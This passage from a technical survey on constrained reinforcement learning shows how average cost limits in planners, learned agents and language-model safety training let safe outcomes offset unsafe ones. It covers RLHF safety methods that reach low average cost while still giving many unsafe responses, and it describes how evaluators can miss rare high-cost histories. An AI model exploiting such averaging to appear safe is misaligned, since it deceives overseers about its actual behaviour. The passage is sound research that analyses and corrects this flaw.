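The table compares the constraints with a budget or cap of 1. For the belief constraint, the limit applies to the total expected cost along each history. Where a method assumes visible states, the agent's belief replaces the state. The last column gives the best policy in the alarm example and its expected reward.

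| Constraint | Offsetting across observations | Offsetting across time | Offsetting by randomising | Offsetting by luck in the hidden state | Alarm example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget | yes | yes | yes | yes | always proceeds: 10 |
| Recursive constraint | no | yes | no | yes | stops at every alarm: 9.5 |
| Subprocess caps | up to the next state's cap | only among future costs | yes | yes | proceeds at one alarm in twelve: 9.54 |
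| Anytime constraint | no | yes | no | no | never proceeds: 0 |
| Belief constraint, $\epsilon = 0$ | no | yes | no | yes | stops at every alarm: 9.5 |
| Belief constraint, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | yes, on 5% of histories | yes | yes, on 5% of histories | yes | always proceeds: 10 |
| SOOPER test | yes | yes | no | until the agent sees the cost | stops at every alarm: 9.5 |

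## Trained agents and language models under average cost limits

A planner with a model can calculate the expected cost of each history. An agent that learns from experience usually has no such model, and its training algorithm often tracks only the average cost over a batch of runs. The algorithm raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ on cost when that average is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under.

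Updating the penalty weight on cost from the mean alone lets low costs in ordinary runs offset high costs in runs with alarms. Suppose an agent learns the alarm example with a budget of 1 and a penalty weight that starts at zero. Once it has learned to proceed every time, its average cost is 0.79, so apart from sampling noise the weight stays at zero and nothing discourages the agent from ignoring alarms. A batch of 200 runs would contain about ten with alarms, at an average cost of 12, but the update uses only the mean over all 200.

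Protecting the agent against errors in a learned model does not remove the averaging. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw many plausible models of the environment and require the policy to meet the cost limit under each one throughout training. Under each model, however, they still average the cost over starting states and random disturbances.

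### Learning from a window of recent observations

Hidden states make learning harder because the history keeps growing. Zaccaria and colleagues keep only the last $l+1$ observations and the $l$ actions between them, and treat this window as the state. Their algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. **Update the policy.** In each window $g$, it multiplies the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta_1 Q(g,a)}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. $Q(g,a)$ is the estimated future reward minus $\lambda$ times the estimated future cost, and $\eta_1$ is a step size.
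2. **Update the price.** It adds $\eta_2(\hat V_C - d)$ to $\lambda$, where $\hat V_C$ is the estimated average cost from the start, $d$ is the limit and $\eta_2$ is another step size. The price stays between zero and a fixed maximum.

Every window therefore has the same price.

Dropping old observations changes what the agent believes about the state. To limit the error, Zaccaria and colleagues assume that old information fades. If two agents with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by a factor of at most $1-\kappa$, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. When the reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, the window then changes a policy's expected total reward or cost by at most

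$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, this bound is 12.5 for $l=4$, which is uninformative because no total can exceed 10. For $l=10$ it is about 0.2, but the number of windows grows exponentially with $l$. With five observations and four actions, there are 800,000 full windows for $l=4$ and about 51 trillion for $l=10$.

The cave problem does not meet the assumption. Its tunnel never changes, so an old reading is as informative as a new one. If two rovers with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.1 both read "rocky", their beliefs move further apart, to 0.8 and 0.31. The same can happen with any persistent hidden fault, so the guarantee may not apply where an old warning still matters.

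Where the assumption holds, the guarantee covers the average reward and average violation of the $K$ policies that the algorithm produces during training. Apart from the window error and the error in estimating values, both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. A designer can allow for the window error by setting $d$ below the true limit by $\delta(l)$.

The violation measure averages the costs of all $K$ policies before comparing them with the limit, so a policy under the limit can offset one over it. Zaccaria and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover each policy or the final one. It also does not cover individual histories, because each policy's cost is already an average over histories.

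They tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid where the agent has to reach a goal and each step in an unsafe cell costs 1. The agent sees only one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and the label is sometimes wrong. The limit on expected discounted cost was 0.692. After 10,000 rounds of training, the averages over all the policies were:

| Past steps in the window | Reward | Cost above the limit |
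|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.24 |

A longer window improved both figures, but even with four past steps the average cost was 34% over the limit. In these runs, $d$ was not lowered to allow for the window error. A planner that kept the full belief earned 3.43 while staying within the limit. The results do not separate costs by what the agent had observed, so they do not show whether low costs on some histories offset high costs on others.

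### When a short memory merges histories

Suppose the agent in the alarm example has to decide several steps after the detector reading, when the reading has dropped out of its window. It can then no longer treat alarms differently from other readings. The probability of a fault given the window is about 0.04, and the expected cost of proceeding is 0.79, whatever the reading was.

With a budget of 1, the agent would always proceed. It would do so even under a recursive constraint if the designer calculated costs from the window, because the window merges the two histories and their average cost, 0.79, is within the budget. The recursive constraint was meant to prevent this averaging.

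With an average budget of 0.5, the short memory reduces reward instead. An agent that has forgotten the reading can proceed only 63% of the time, at random, and earns 6.33 instead of 9.76. Under a recursive constraint with the same budget, it could never proceed and would earn 0 instead of 9.5.

A learned memory can lose the alarm in another way. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that learn to predict the consequences of actions, argues on conceptual rather than experimental grounds that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. In the alarm example, proceeding earns 10 with or without an alarm, so a memory trained only to predict reward gains nothing by storing the alarm.

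### Safety limits averaged over prompts

The training of a language model can be a one-step version of the same problem. The prompt is the observation, the whole response is the action, and the run then ends. Safe RLHF, a widely used method, trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. It then solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le \hat c,$$

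where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $R$ is the helpfulness score and $C$ is the cost score. The KL term keeps the model $\pi$ close to its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Because the expected cost is an average over prompts, harmless responses to some prompts can offset harmful responses to others.

Researchers still use average cost limits. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the average cost from several responses to each sampled prompt and increases a single penalty when the average is over the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the same trade-off between reward and cost during text generation, without retraining the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the limit holds, but that limit is also on average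 cost.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in the average cost. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, and any cost above zero counts as unsafe. The average is −2.5, which is within the limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

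Negative scores make this possible. If costs could not be negative, a limit of zero would rule out every response with any cost. The scale also matters, because the cost model treats each score as the log-odds that a response is unsafe. Lowering one response's score from −5 to −10 reduces its probability of being unsafe only from 0.7% to 0.005%. But another response's score can then rise from 0 to 5 without changing the average, which raises its probability of being unsafe from 50% to 99%.

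Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so every safe response counts as zero, however low its score. In each training batch, the algorithm optimizes only helpfulness on the safe responses and balances helpfulness against cost on the unsafe ones, using a penalty $\lambda$. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average of $\max(C, 0)$, up to a cap, and never falls.

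All prompts still have the same $\lambda$, but safe responses can no longer cancel out unsafe ones. The aim is for every possible response to have a cost of at most zero. In a one-step problem, this amounts to the recursive constraint with a budget of zero. But because $\lambda$ has a cap, the model can still gain from an unsafe response that is helpful enough.

The table shows their results for two models. SACPO is another method with an average limit, which trains for safety and helpfulness in turn.

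| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
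| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF brought Llama's average cost well below zero, but 23% of its responses were still unsafe. RePO cut this to 9%. The comparison is fairer for Llama than for Alpaca, because Peng and colleagues trained all three Llama versions themselves, but for Alpaca they compared RePO with models other researchers had released. The cost model's figures may be too favorable, since RePO used the same kind of cost model in training. GPT-4 judged far fewer responses safe, although on a different set of prompts.

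Another of their experiments, which bears more directly on offsetting, started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer. This is what one would expect if the limit had slack. RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

### Limits for groups, tails and single prompts

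More recent methods differ in which costs they average together. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) sets one limit on how often a model helps with harmful requests and another on how often it refuses benign ones, each with its own multiplier. Good answers to benign requests can no longer offset help with harmful ones, but refusing some harmful requests can still offset helping with others. For example, a model could stay within a 5% limit while helping with every request on a topic that makes up 4% of the harmful requests, if it refused all the others.

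In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of costs. In effect, they rank the responses of the new model and the starting model by cost and compare those at the same rank. They add up the differences at the ranks where the new model's cost is lower and require the total to reach a set amount. Ranks where the new model's cost is higher do not count against it, so the constraint alone would let the worst responses get worse if harmless ones improved enough. Their guarantee depends on such increases disappearing, which they say typically happens as training converges.

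Giving weight only to the highest costs avoids much of this problem. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, this version gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but was less helpful. The version with equal weights gave safe responses 92% of the time. Both versions pool all prompts, so the constraint does not depend on which prompts receive the harmful responses.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give each training example its own limit and its own multiplier, much as Stocco and colleagues' search gives each history its own price. For safety, they require the probability of a set refusal to be high enough for every harmful prompt and low enough for every harmless one. They also tested the method on choosing when to call a software tool and on ranking search results. The table shows the average constraint loss for the worst 5% of test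 examples, where lower is better:

| Task | Average limit | Limit for each example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking search results | 120 | 2.4 |
| Calling tools | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing harmful prompts | 0.31 | 0.09 |

In the ranking task, tightening the average limit did not reduce the largest violations. In the safety task, the model with separate limits refused all harmful test prompts, and its score for following harmless instructions fell by 5%. With an average limit, the model's score fell by 9% when it reached the same refusal rate.

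A new prompt has no multiplier, so the method depends on the model generalizing from its training examples. The model did generalize in these tests, but Hounie and colleagues do not prove a bound for new prompts. Training must also repeat the same examples, which is easy with a fixed set of prompts, but an agent exploring a POMDP may never see a particular long history twice.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies a limit within each response. As the model generates text, the method updates the remaining safety budget using much the same recursion as an RC-POMDP. The method aims to keep the cost within the budget with probability one, instead of on average.

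Peng, Chittepu, Hounie and their colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters. They showed that a model can have a low average cost and still give many unsafe responses, and that penalizing each violation can reduce their number. They did not test long conversations, where a rare sequence of earlier messages might lead to a harmful response. If training limited only the average cost per conversation, the same mathematics would allow low-cost conversations to offset harmful ones, but this is an inference by analogy.

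### Finding offsetting in test runs

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an overall average can hide a difference between situations. An agent faces one of two equally likely situations. A cautious plan earns 0.8 in both, but breaks a limit 10% of the time in one and never in the other. Deferring earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit.

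If only the average violation rate has to stay within 5%, the agent can use the cautious plan in both situations and earn 0.8. If the rate has to stay within 5% in each situation, the agent must defer in the riskier one, and its average reward falls to 0.55. In simulations with several scenarios, Bagci and colleagues found that an agent could meet its average limit and still have almost four times the permitted violation rate in one scenario.

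To look for this in a trained agent, an evaluator can group test runs by what the agent had observed when it acted, and compare the mean total cost of each group with the budget. If an agent always proceeds in the alarm example, 1,000 test runs would look roughly like this:

| Observation | Runs | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 950 | 0.2 |
| Alarm | 50 | 12 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 0.79 |

The standard error for the alarm group is about 1.4, so 50 runs are enough to show that its expected cost is far over the budget of 1.

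The evaluator must group runs by what the agent had observed, not by how the runs ended. Each run with a fault costs 20, but that cost is bad luck if the agent had seen a "clear" reading. The evaluator should also check whether a lower-cost action was available, because an unavoidable cost does not show that the agent traded safety for reward.

If an evaluator groups histories too broadly, averaging within each group can again hide unsafe actions on rare histories. Even if the agent remembers only its latest observation, the evaluator should group histories by the full record. Otherwise, histories with an old alarm will be averaged with histories without one. In Hounie and colleagues' tool-calling tests, two methods had similar overall accuracy but quite different results on each kind of request. Training with an average limit made the model better at recognizing requests it could not answer,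 but worse at asking follow-up questions.

Rare histories require many runs. If a history has probability $p$ and runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Probability of the history | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
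| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

In the 1,000 test runs that Ho and colleagues used per policy, a history with probability 0.001 per run would have about a 37% chance of never appearing. A single appearance would also give little information about the history's expected cost. An evaluator would need about 40,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least 30 times.

An evaluator cannot detect a rare, high-cost history from the overall mean until the history appears in a run. Suppose the budget is 1 and the mean cost of all other runs is 0.2. A history with probability 0.001 can then cost about 800 without breaking the budget, but an evaluator who happened to miss it in 3,000 runs would measure a mean of about 0.2.

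With a simulator, an evaluator can instead start runs from the history in question, and should draw the hidden state from the belief for that history. After an alarm, the evaluator should simulate a fault in 60% of runs, because simulating one in every run would exaggerate the cost. For a language model, the evaluator can test equal numbers of prompts from each category, even if some categories are rare in normal use.

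This works only for histories that the evaluator has thought of. The evaluator can look for others in high-cost runs, but a group chosen because its runs had high costs will look bad even if the cause was chance, so the evaluator has to test that group on new runs.
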